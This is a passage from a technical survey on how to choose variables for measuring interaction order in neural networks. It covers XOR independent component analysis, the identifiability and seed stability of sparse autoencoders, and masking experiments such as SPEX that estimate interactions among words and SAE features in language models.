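Other philosophers reply that some properties are natural and others are gerrymandered. "Green" and "rainy" would then correspond to real divisions in the world, and only natural properties should count when we measure accuracy. But it is hard to know which properties are natural. Suppose we learn only that it is rainy. Theories A and B differ only about rain, so A must be closer to the truth if the first vocabulary is the right one. In the second vocabulary, B could still be closer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that evidence might show which properties are natural if they have a detectable sign, such as taking part in causal relations.

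Pavel Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. He held that a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities are its neighbours. "Hot, rainy, windy" and "not hot, rainy, windy" differ in one respect, while their supposed translations differ in three. This removes the contradiction, but it would also mean that two people who describe the same weather in different words could not compare their theories. The equivalent move for interaction order would be to treat it as a property of a function together with its variables, but that would not settle which variables to use for a network.

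### Independence

One could require the variables to be statistically independent. This requirement can't single out one set if the variables are independent fair bits, because every XOR change of variables produces another set of independent fair bits, and no amount of data can help us choose between them.

When independent bits are biased, however, mixing them with XOR makes them look more like fair coins. If a bit is on with probability $p$, its average in $\pm1$ coding is $\theta = 1-2p$, which is zero for a fair coin. The XOR of two independent bits is their product in this coding, so its average is $\theta_1\theta_2$. This is closer to zero than either bit's average, unless one of the bits is fair or constant.

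Entropy measures this effect. It is the average information, in bits, that one gains by learning a variable's value, and it is highest for a fair coin. Take two independent bits that are each on 1 per cent of the time:

| Variables | First entropy | Second entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original bits | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.162 |
| Their XOR and the second bit | 0.140 | 0.081 | 0.221 |

The XOR is on 1.98 per cent of the time. Replacing the first bit with the XOR loses no information, so the joint entropy of the pair is still 0.162 bits. The separate entropies of the XOR and the second bit add up to about 0.06 bits more than that, because the two variables share that much information. An analyst who saw only these two variables could recover the original pair by looking for the set whose separate entropies have the lowest sum.

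Yeredor (2010), in *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields*, proved when this works in general. When independent, non-constant bits pass through an unknown XOR change, an analyst who knows the exact probabilities of the resulting bits can recover the original bits, up to their order, if and only if none of them is a fair coin. For instance, if $s_1$ is fair and $s_2$ is not, then $s_1\oplus s_2$ is also fair and independent of $s_2$, so the analyst can't tell whether $s_1$ or $s_1\oplus s_2$ was the original bit.

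The proof uses the same inequality as the example. In any other set of XORs, at least one new bit combines two or more original bits and has higher entropy than any of them. The sum of the entropies is therefore lowest only for the original set. Yeredor also showed that for bits, finding XORs that are independent in pairs is enough, which is easier to test than full independence. With five possible values per variable and addition modulo 5, pairwise independence is not enough.

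In classical independent component analysis, where the mixtures are weighted sums of real numbers, normal distributions rather than fair coins prevent the sources from being identified, so at most one source may be normal. Any rotation of two independent standard normal variables gives another independent pair, but rotating the directions by 45 degrees reduces the order-2 share of $z_1z_2$ from 1 to 0.

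One of Yeredor's algorithms finds the best XORs by computing the entropies of all $2^n-1$ parities, then repeatedly selecting the one with the lowest entropy that is not an XOR of those already selected. De Mulatier and colleagues' search begins with the same selection, since the most biased bits have the lowest entropy. But the votes of Supreme Court justices are not mixtures of independent bits, so the theorem does not show that agreement between justices is more basic than their votes. Estimating all the probabilities also takes many more than $2^n$ observations, which rules out the exact method for thousands of features.

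The theorem also assumes that the mixing uses XOR. *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields* (2018) mentions work on mixtures by OR, which can lose information. In a language model, we can't safely assume either XOR mixing or independence, since features such as "dog" and "corgi" depend on each other. Even if a set of variables has low total entropy, later layers may use a different set.

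### Sparsity and the uniqueness of a dictionary

Sparse autoencoders use a different criterion, that only a few features should be active at once. They come from dictionary learning, an older field that established conditions under which sparsity determines the features. Dictionary learning models each activation vector as $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The spark of $D$ is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent.

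*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states the classical result that codes with $k$ nonzero entries are unique if the dictionary's spark exceeds $2k$. If two different codes gave the same $x$, their difference would combine at most $2k$ directions to give zero, so those directions would be linearly dependent, which a spark above $2k$ rules out. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, so the condition can hold for up to 384 active features, however many features the dictionary contains.

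The same condition can determine an unknown dictionary, up to the order and scale of its features. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitably chosen examples are enough for $m$ features with $k$ active at a time. For 1,000 features with three active at a time, that is about $8\times10^{16}$ examples, though fewer may be enough. According to the paper, a large enough random sample also typically gives a unique answer.

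The condition could not hold in Anders and colleagues' toy model, which had two features active at a time in a two-dimensional space. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark was at most 3, but the condition required it to exceed 4. This allowed the autoencoders to learn the diagonals.

Real autoencoders also leave some reconstruction error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) replaces the spark with a condition that tolerates error and is easier to check. It requires that, for any two inputs, the directions active on either be nearly perpendicular, so that $\|Dz\|^2$ stays close to $\|z\|^2$ for every code built from them. If two autoencoders meet this condition, reconstruct accurately and are trained on data with sufficiently varied combinations of features, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, up to order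 and sign. The disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

The requirement of varied combinations excludes some natural features, because for every feature, some pairs of inputs must share that feature and no other. If "dog" is on for every corgi, two inputs can never share "corgi" alone. Absorption, in which "dog" turns off for corgis, removes this obstacle, but the resulting features no longer match the ordinary concepts.

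Even when the dictionary is known, the codes can be ambiguous. If the three directions are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then $v_1 + v_2 = -v_3$, so the same activation can be written with a coefficient of 1 on each of the first two features or a coefficient of −1 on the third. An interaction between the first two features would then be hard to distinguish from an effect of the third.

The encoder can also fail to find a code even when that code is unique. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) compares two ways of reading $k$ active features out of $m$. The number of dimensions needed grows as $k\log(m/k)$ for a nonlinear search, and almost as fast as $k^2$ when each feature is read with a weighted sum. A standard sparse autoencoder computes weighted sums and then discards the small ones, so it can fail on activations that a slower search would decode.

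Nelson and colleagues therefore tried autoencoders that allow negative coefficients, penalise directions that are far from perpendicular, and compute the code in several steps. They compared pairs of training runs by the cosine similarity of matched directions and by the overlap of the active features, which is the number active in both runs divided by the number active in either:

| Data | Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
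|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, random directions | Standard (TopK) | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic, random directions | With all three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | Standard (TopK) | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | Negative coefficients only | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

TopK means that the autoencoder keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients. On the synthetic data, which consisted of sparse sums of fixed directions, the full method made training almost perfectly repeatable. On a language model, it gave the most accurate reconstructions but the least agreement between training runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this low agreement to the difficulty of optimisation. Another possible explanation is that the activations are not sparse sums of one fixed set of directions, and the experiment does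 not distinguish between the two.

### What changes with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. On the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, with about 32,000 features, 42 per cent were shared. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30 per cent were. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

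Features that appeared in only one run were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest match in the other run was a feature for characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a list of the features the model uses.

The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients agreed more than TopK ones. According to Nelson and colleagues, *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability researchers should prioritize consistent features, found more stable TopK dictionaries using a similar cosine measure.

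Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the features that don't reappear in other training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in nearly every run, and 10 per cent in almost none. With more training, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 per cent.

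The unstable features responded mostly to word fragments, punctuation and similar surface details. They also had less effect on the model. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to compensate for their lower activity, still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions.

The unstable features' individual directions changed between runs, but together the features occupied much the same part of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders found the other 80 reliably, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because different runs divided the plane differently. How a run divides the plane can affect interaction order. If a later layer computes $z_1z_2$ from two coordinates of a plane, the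 order could be 2 with one run's directions and 1 with another run's, turned by 45 degrees.

A reproducible dictionary isn't necessarily the right one. In Anders and colleagues' toy model with independent strengths, nearly every run found the same four pairs instead of the features that had generated the data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, penalising the sum of the coefficients made 81 per cent of features stable, but the reconstructions explained 83 per cent of the variance instead of 89. It is safer to infer that a dictionary is wrong when it can't be reproduced. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many still received plausible descriptions.

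Researchers can also compare features by their effects on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature in one dictionary affects the output in the same way as removing its match in another. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that passed this test rose between layers 6 and 11. This kind of agreement is more relevant to interaction order than similarity in direction, because interaction order describes effects on the output.

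### Changing one variable at a time

Philosophers hoped for a causal sign of natural properties. One possible sign is that each can be changed without changing the others. For bits, this criterion works if the possible changes are specified. Suppose there are $n$ switches, each of which flips a fixed set of the recorded bits, and no switch has the same effect as a combination of the others. Then there is exactly one set of XORs, up to order and negation, in which every switch changes a single variable. If the $i$th column of the matrix $A$ marks the bits that switch $i$ flips, and $b = Ac$, then pressing that switch changes only $c_i$.

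Without a given set of switches, the criterion can't single out one set of variables, because every set allows separate changes by its own standard. In the three-bit example, flipping $y_1$ alone is the same as flipping $x_1$ alone, but flipping $y_2$ while keeping $y_1$ and $y_3$ fixed means flipping both $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the weather example, we would need to know whether rain can change while heat and wind stay the same.

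The words in a language model's input are natural variables to change separately, since one can replace one word and leave the rest. Activations offer no similar natural choice, because an experimenter can add any vector to them, as easily along a rotated or random direction as along a feature direction. The network's components are a more natural choice, since a neuron or a layer changes the activations only in certain directions.

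### Coordinates that the nonlinearity favours

A network's construction singles out some coordinates. Most nonlinear layers apply the same function to each number separately, so their effect depends on the coordinates used. For example, a ReLU layer replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. In the coordinates $t_1+t_2$ and $t_1-t_2$, the same vector is $(0,2)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

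Suppose an invertible matrix $B$ gives new coordinates in which a ReLU layer still applies ReLU to each number separately, so that $\mathrm{ReLU}(Bt) = B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for every $t$. Setting $t$ to a coordinate vector shows that the columns of $B$ have no negative entries. Setting $t$ to the difference of two coordinate vectors gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(b_i - b_j) = b_i$, so column $b_j$ must be zero wherever column $b_i$ is positive. No two columns are positive in the same place, and since $B$ is invertible, it can only reorder the coordinates and multiply them by positive numbers. Paulo and Belrose mention both symmetries and note that autoencoder training usually removes the rescaling by fixing the length of each feature's direction.

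Neurons are therefore special coordinates, unlike feature directions. Reordering or rescaling them doesn't change any interaction order, so the output's order in a layer's neurons is well defined. But single neurons are rarely interpretable, and the output can have low order in them trivially, as it does in a network with one hidden layer.

The criterion doesn't apply directly to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Other parts of the network read the stream through weight matrices, so, apart from details of normalisation, one can rotate the stream and rotate the matrices to match without changing any output. The construction of the network therefore gives the stream no preferred directions. Researchers often train sparse autoencoders on residual stream activations, as in the GPT-2 experiments with 96 runs.

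### Symmetries of training

Training could favour some variables even where the construction does not, but a fully connected network trained by plain gradient descent learns equally well from the original inputs and from rotated ones if its starting weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. If the first layer computes $Wx$ and we rotate every input by a matrix $R$, the weights $WR^T$ produce the same values as before, because $WR^TRx = Wx$. These weights are exactly as probable a starting point as $W$, and each step of gradient descent preserves the match between the two networks.

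A rotation or reflection makes each new variable a weighted sum of the old ones. For bits in $\pm1$ coding, the only rotations and reflections that turn bits into bits are therefore permutations and flips, which preserve every interaction order. An XOR change multiplies bits, so it isn't a rotation, and the same task may be easy for a network to learn in one set of bits and hard in another. The widely used optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the symmetry under general rotations but keeps the symmetry under permutations and flips.

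Abbe and Boix-Adsera (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, used symmetries of this kind to prove limits on what networks can learn by noisy gradient descent. With permutations, the difficulty comes from the number of candidate targets. If the target is the parity of ten bits out of 20, a training method that treats all inputs alike has to distinguish it from 184,755 other parities of ten bits, all uncorrelated with it. If one of the inputs is already that parity, the method has only 20 single bits to consider.

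When several functions fit the training data, networks may also tend to learn one of low degree. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studied training sets that leave out part of the possible inputs. In several simplified models and some transformers, training tended towards the solution with its Fourier weight on the smallest possible subsets of variables. With larger learning rates, this was only approximately true.

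Goodman's problem shows how such a preference depends on the inputs. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for things examined before the date and $-1$ for later ones, and let $x_2$ record whether a thing is green. If every training example has $x_1 = +1$ and the label is $x_2$, then $x_2$ and $x_1x_2$ fit equally well. A network that receives $x_1$ and $x_2$ and prefers low degree will learn $x_2$. If the second input is instead $y_2 = x_1x_2$, which records whether the thing is grue, the training examples look the same, but the lowest-degree function that fits them is now $y_2$. A network with the same preference will therefore learn $y_2$ and give the opposite answer for every later thing.

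A bias towards low degree therefore favours low degree in whichever variables the network receives. For a language model, these are the words or word fragments at each position in the text. Low order in those variables would not imply low order in the features of a dictionary trained on the middle layers, where a single feature may already combine many words.

### Choosing features so that interactions are few

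One can also optimise directly for simple interactions, rather than hoping that they follow from independence or sparsity. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) does this with a linear change of variables in each layer. The method starts from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each variable on each variable of the next layer. It discards directions that don't affect later computation, aligns the remaining ones with the singular vectors of the Jacobian, and scales them by their importance. The aim is a basis in which each variable affects only a few variables in the next layer.

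In small networks trained on modular addition and on CIFAR-10 images, the resulting variables were more relevant to the computation and more sparsely connected than those from principal component analysis, which chooses directions by variance alone. In language models, the method did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues concluded that it was not applicable to large language models in its current form.

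Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries instead of bases in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one autoencoder on the inputs of a layer and another on its outputs, with a penalty on the derivatives of the output features with respect to the input features. The penalty made the connections between input and output features considerably sparser, and the language model performed about as well with the reconstructions as with those of ordinary autoencoders. The layers were also approximately linear when written in the new features.

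Sparse connections and low interaction order are different properties. The sum of 1,000 features has order 1, while the product of only three has order 3. If an output depends on the same $k$ features for every input, its order is at most $k$, but this limit fails if the relevant features change from input to input. Interactions can also occur in a function that is linear in each feature when the others are held fixed, such as $ab$.

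A method that searches for features with few interactions will often find them whatever the network does. For example, a linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million connections, but in the bases given by its singular vectors it has at most 1,000, one for each pair of matching variables. Every matrix can be simplified this way, including a random one. In a stack of invertible linear layers, one can even label each layer's state by the original input that produced it, so that every layer leaves its variables unchanged. Reporting these sparse connections as a discovery about the network would be circular, since the choice of variables guarantees them.

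The circularity depends on how much freedom the search has. Every quadratic form has an additive basis, so finding one provides no information about the weights. Finding one for a cubic form in many variables would be surprising, unless the search may use far more directions than dimensions, in which case that result is uninformative too. A failed search is never circular. The Local Interaction Basis was designed to make connections sparse, so its weak results on language models are evidence about that kind of linear change of variables.

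Farnik, Lawson and colleagues addressed the problem by also applying their method to a language model with randomised weights. The connections became sparser in the trained model than in the random one, so the penalty alone does not explain the result. This is evidence that training makes sparse descriptions possible, but it doesn't show that the features in those descriptions are the model's own variables, because another dictionary might achieve the same sparsity with different features. One could test that by training several such dictionaries from different seeds and comparing their connections as well as their directions.

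## How interaction order has been measured in language models

An experimenter can choose variables in advance, such as the words of a prompt, instead of searching for a network's own variables. Keeping or masking each of $n$ words gives $2^n$ possible inputs. Any number recorded from the model is then a function of $n$ bits, which has a Fourier expansion and therefore an order.

### Masking words and sentences

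Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, estimated such expansions for texts of up to 2,000 words. They used three tasks:

- Film reviews, with words as variables. The output was the score that DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify reviews, gave to "positive".
- HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as variables.
- DROP, whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph, with words as variables.

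For the two question-answering tasks, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct first answered from the complete text. The output was the probability the model assigned to that answer when parts of the text were missing.

A text of 1,000 words has $2^{1000}$ coefficients, so SPEX relies on only a few of them being large. It finds these in three steps:

1. Query the model on 256 masks, chosen so that the coefficients fall into 256 groups and only the sum of each group is visible. If large coefficients are rare, many groups contain just one.
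2. XOR every mask with a fixed pattern and query the model again. This reverses the sign of a coefficient exactly when its subset shares an odd number of words with the pattern.
3. Repeat with other patterns. If a group contains one large coefficient, its sequence of signs identifies the subset. The patterns come from an error-correcting code, so SPEX can tolerate some wrong signs.

With three sets of groups, a text of 1,000 words takes about 43,000 queries. Kang and colleagues tested each expansion on 10,000 new random masks and compared it with fits that include every term up to a fixed order. The table gives the share of the output's variance that each explains, with gaps where there were too many terms to fit:

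| Text | Order 1 | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | | 0.97 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | | | | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | | | | 0.63 |

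The first-order residual is one minus the first column. It is 0.16 for the shortest reviews but 0.62 for the shortest HotpotQA texts, where answering may require combining two or three sentences. In one HotpotQA text of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order term consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

Most terms that SPEX found contained fewer than five words or sentences. However, Kang and colleagues had set the error correction to handle subsets of up to about five, so the method was likely to miss larger ones. It found an average of 370 terms in the shortest reviews and 82 in the longest, where it left 29 per cent of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance could come from many small terms or from terms of high order.

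Random masks also limit what these figures describe. If we keep each of 1,000 words with probability one half, nearly every mask removes between 450 and 550 of them. An expansion can predict the model's output on such fragments well and still be wrong about a text with only two words missing.

### Large terms and their subsets

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold by using a pattern in the coefficients. When a set of words had a large coefficient, the sets formed by removing one of its words usually had large coefficients too. This held for more than 80 per cent of these smaller sets in 20 samples from a review task and an image-captioning task.

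Decision trees learn such patterns easily because they split on one word at a time. Butler and colleagues therefore fitted a sum of small decision trees to the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs and calculated the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set. The language tasks were the same as before, with 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the questions. The expansions were roughly 15 to 25 per cent more accurate than additive ones. A tree that splits on at most $d$ words along any path has order at most $d$, so the maximum depth again limits the orders the method can find.

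This regularity partly results from the coding. The AND of three words has equally large coefficients on all seven non-empty subsets, so a model that responds to a phrase will show the pattern automatically. The regularity also depends on the variables. The function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ fits the pattern exactly, but its terms contain no loop, so an XOR change of variables turns it into $y_1+y_2+y_3$.

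Butler and colleagues also used attention heads as variables. These are the transformer components that move information between positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers.

### All combinations of ten words

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses fewer variables but tests every combination of them. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, selected ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the words in $T$ remain, the interaction of a set $S$ is

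$$I(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The interaction between two words is the output with both, minus the two outputs with only one of them, plus the output with neither. Apart from the constant, these interactions are the coefficients of the polynomial in 0/1 coding, so each measures a joint effect when the other selected words are masked.

Ren and colleagues counted an interaction as salient if it exceeded 5 per cent of the largest one. Out of 1,024 sets, they found an average of 29 in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B. High-order interactions were usually close to zero. They also proved that salient interactions must be few under three conditions, provided that positive and negative effects do not nearly cancel:

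- No interaction exceeds some order $M$.
- On average, the output rises as more words remain.
- The average output does not fall too steeply as words are masked.

The first condition assumes a limit on the order, so the theorem cannot be evidence for such a limit. The theorem concerns the number of interactions. In the numerical comparison, $M$ was 9 out of a possible 10. The second condition held for 85 to 90 per cent of the sentences.

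Ren and colleagues list parity as an exception because it violates the second condition. They also discuss a network that recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. Expressing this OR with ANDs takes a huge number of terms, and they suggest treating it as a single concept, which would mean adding a derived variable.

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) includes such ORs as explicit terms, each of which contributes when at least one word in its set remains. For language models, Zhang, Ren and Lou selected ten words or phrases by hand in each of 100 sentences and recorded the log-odds of the next token. The models included Phi-4 and versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Across these and several image and shape classifiers, the average number of salient terms ranged from 10 to 79, and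 the 100 largest terms explained 99.7 per cent of the variance.

There are 2,048 possible AND and OR terms but only 1,024 masked inputs, so the same outputs have many exact expansions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns to split every output into an AND part and an OR part. It tries to make the terms as sparse as possible by minimizing the sum of the absolute sizes of their effects. Allowing OR terms can greatly shorten the list, since the OR of ten words is one term instead of 1,023 AND terms. It cannot lower the highest order, because an OR of $k$ words also has order $k$ in the usual AND-only expansion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AND and OR terms are not the only possible representation of what a network computes.

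High-order interactions are also hard to measure in this form. The interaction of all ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors of 0.01 in each output produce an error of about 0.32. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes learning a small noise term and removing it before computing the interactions. This is reasonable if the small fluctuations are noise, but it could also remove real high-order effects. A Fourier coefficient divides the same kind of sum by 1,024, which is one reason Kang and colleagues preferred it.

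The later proof by Zhang and colleagues replaces the limit on order with a smoothness condition. It requires the average output over all inputs with the same number of unmasked words to rise steadily and smoothly as that number increases. An XOR change of variables would group the inputs differently, so the condition could hold in one set of variables and fail in another.

### What hand-chosen parts assume

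*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) describes the usual compromise for long prompts, which is to select some words as variables and leave the rest unchanged in the prompt. Fixing words can lower the order but never raise it, because it can only shorten or merge the terms of an expansion. Grouping words into sentences can also lower the order but never raise it, because a term with $k$ words involves at most $k$ sentences. If a model's answer depends jointly on ten words in the same sentence, its order is 10 when the variables are words and 1 when they are sentences.

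The results for ten words or for whole sentences therefore don't rule out much higher orders among all the words of the text. They also depend on masking being a sensible way to turn a word "off". Masking produces texts that nobody would write, and the model may not respond to them as it does to ordinary text. Image researchers have the same problem with blank patches. *HullProbe* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) instead swapped six parts between pictures of ships, because swapped parts look more plausible, and tested all 64 combinations.

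### Keeping and removing SAE features

Ma and colleagues measured interactions between the features of a sparse autoencoder and then changed the variables to see whether the result depended on them. For each prompt, they took the activation vector at one layer and one position and selected its 16 most active features. Feature $i$ contributes a vector $\delta_i$, its coefficient times its direction. If the experimenter keeps the features in a subset $S$, the activation becomes

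$$h(S) = h_0 + \sum_{i\in S}\delta_i .$$

The vector $h_0$ contains everything else, including the part of the activation that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Keeping all 16 features therefore reproduces the original activation exactly. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and the experimenter records its output.

Ma and colleagues measured interaction order for six behaviours at one layer in each of three language models: layer 21 of Llama-3.1 8B, layer 22 of Gemma-3 4B and layer 24 of Mistral-7B. The behaviours were copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, working out which of two people receives something, and comparing numbers. The output was usually the difference between the model's scores for a right and a wrong answer.

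They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, keeping each feature with probability one half. They fitted an additive model to 256 of these and measured the first-order residual on the other 128. Across settings of 1,000 prompts each, the median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so individual effects explained about 92 to 98.5 per cent of the variance.

A low residual could mean that the features are good variables, or that the rest of the network is nearly linear in this region. To separate these explanations, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions by mixtures of them,

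$$\delta'_j = \sum_i Q_{ij}\,\delta_i ,$$

where $Q$ is a random rotation whose rows each add up to 1. The new contributions span the same subspace and have the same total. With three features, for example, one suitable mixture is

$$\delta'_1 = \tfrac13(-\delta_1+2\delta_2+2\delta_3), \quad \delta'_2 = \tfrac13(2\delta_1-\delta_2+2\delta_3), \quad \delta'_3 = \tfrac13(2\delta_1+2\delta_2-\delta_3).$$

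For 100 prompts in each setting, with eight rotations per prompt, the median residuals for SAE features and for rotated directions were:

| Behaviour | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.023 / 0.058 | 0.059 / 0.166 |
| Verb agreement | 0.033 / 0.076 | 0.022 / 0.120 | 0.019 / 0.070 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.039 / 0.081 | 0.024 / 0.141 | 0.109 / 0.149 |
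| Recalling a fact | 0.056 / 0.094 | 0.055 / 0.133 | 0.080 / 0.138 |
| Identifying the recipient | 0.021 / 0.024 | 0.016 / 0.038 | 0.049 / 0.079 |
| Greater than | 0.022 / 0.032 | 0.0646 / 0.0656 | 0.063 / 0.178 |

The SAE features had a lower median residual than their rotations in all 18 settings, and the rotated residual was typically about twice as large. The gap almost vanished for Mistral's number comparisons, where the SAE features had a smaller residual than the median of their rotations on only 54 per cent of prompts. The median residual for SAE features in that setting was 0.042 over the full 1,000 prompts, so the choice of prompts affected the residual far more than the choice of directions.

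### What the rotations hold fixed

The rotations preserve more than the subspace and the total. Write $\varepsilon_i = 1$ if the experimenter keeps contribution $i$ and $\varepsilon_i = -1$ otherwise, and let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the $\delta_i$. The activation is then

$$h_0 + \tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i + \tfrac12 D\varepsilon .$$

Under uniform sampling, the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent fair signs, so the mean of the activation is the first two terms and its covariance is $\tfrac14DD^T$. A rotation preserves the total, so it doesn't change the mean. It replaces $D$ with $DQ$, and since $DQQ^TD^T = DD^T$, it doesn't change the covariance either. The rotated interventions therefore have the same centre as the original ones and the same variance as them along every direction.

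If the output were linear in the activation, both residuals would be zero. The simplest response that can produce a difference is quadratic:

$$g(\varepsilon) = c + b\cdot\varepsilon + \varepsilon^TM\varepsilon ,$$

with a symmetric matrix $M$. The diagonal entries of $M$ only add a constant, because $\varepsilon_i^2 = 1$. Each pair $i<j$ has the coefficient $2m_{ij}$, so the first-order residual is

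$$\frac{P}{|b|^2+P}, \qquad P = 4\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}^2 .$$

The pairwise energy $P$ is thus twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of $M$. A rotation changes $b$ to $Q^Tb$ and $M$ to $Q^TMQ$, which leaves $|b|^2$ and the sum of all squared entries of $M$ unchanged. It can therefore change $P$ only by moving energy between the off-diagonal entries and the diagonal, which has no effect on the variance. A low residual relative to the rotations means that the SAE features nearly diagonalise $M$. Eigenvectors exactly diagonalise the corresponding matrix for one output of a bilinear layer.

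For verb agreement in Mistral, we can estimate how much of the energy lies on the diagonal in the SAE features. The ratio $P/|b|^2$ equals the residual divided by one minus the residual, which is 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.136 for the rotations. The off-diagonal energy in the SAE features is therefore about a sixth of that in the rotated directions. Since the rotated off-diagonal energy cannot exceed the total, at least five sixths of the total must lie on the diagonal in the SAE features. This estimate treats the medians as if they came from one typical prompt with a purely quadratic response. That approximation is reasonable here, because pairwise terms removed 87 per cent of the first-order residual. It would be poor for number comparisons in Gemma, where they removed only 28 per cent.

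The SAE's training used only activations, not the six outputs, so the method did not guarantee this result. The result is evidence that SAE features are better variables than random mixtures of them. But it may partly reflect the lengths of the features' contributions, not only their directions. The entry $m_{ij}$ is proportional to $\delta_i^TH\delta_j$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If one contribution is much longer than the others, its diagonal entry tends to dominate $M$, even if its direction has no special meaning. Mixing divides the long contribution among several variables, which creates interactions.

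In the three-feature example, if the only nonzero entry of $M$ is $m_{11}$, the SAE features have no pairwise energy, but after mixing, 59 per cent of the total squared entries lie off the diagonal. The rotations preserve the covariance but not the lengths of the individual contributions. Comparing the SAE features with other mixtures whose contributions have the same lengths would show how much of the gap is due to their directions.

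Random rotations also give no information about the best possible variables. For a quadratic response, using the eigenvectors of $M$ as variables would remove all the pairwise energy, but they would usually not preserve the total contribution and would vary with the prompt and output. Another dictionary might have a lower residual than the one tested.

When Ma and colleagues increased the number of features from 6 to 20 in Gemma-3 1B, the median residual rose from 0.046 to 0.087 for number comparisons and from 0.021 to 0.032 for copying. Twenty features are a tiny part of a dictionary, and the 16 most active features on a prompt do not necessarily include those that matter most for the model's output.

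### Pairs, steering and depth

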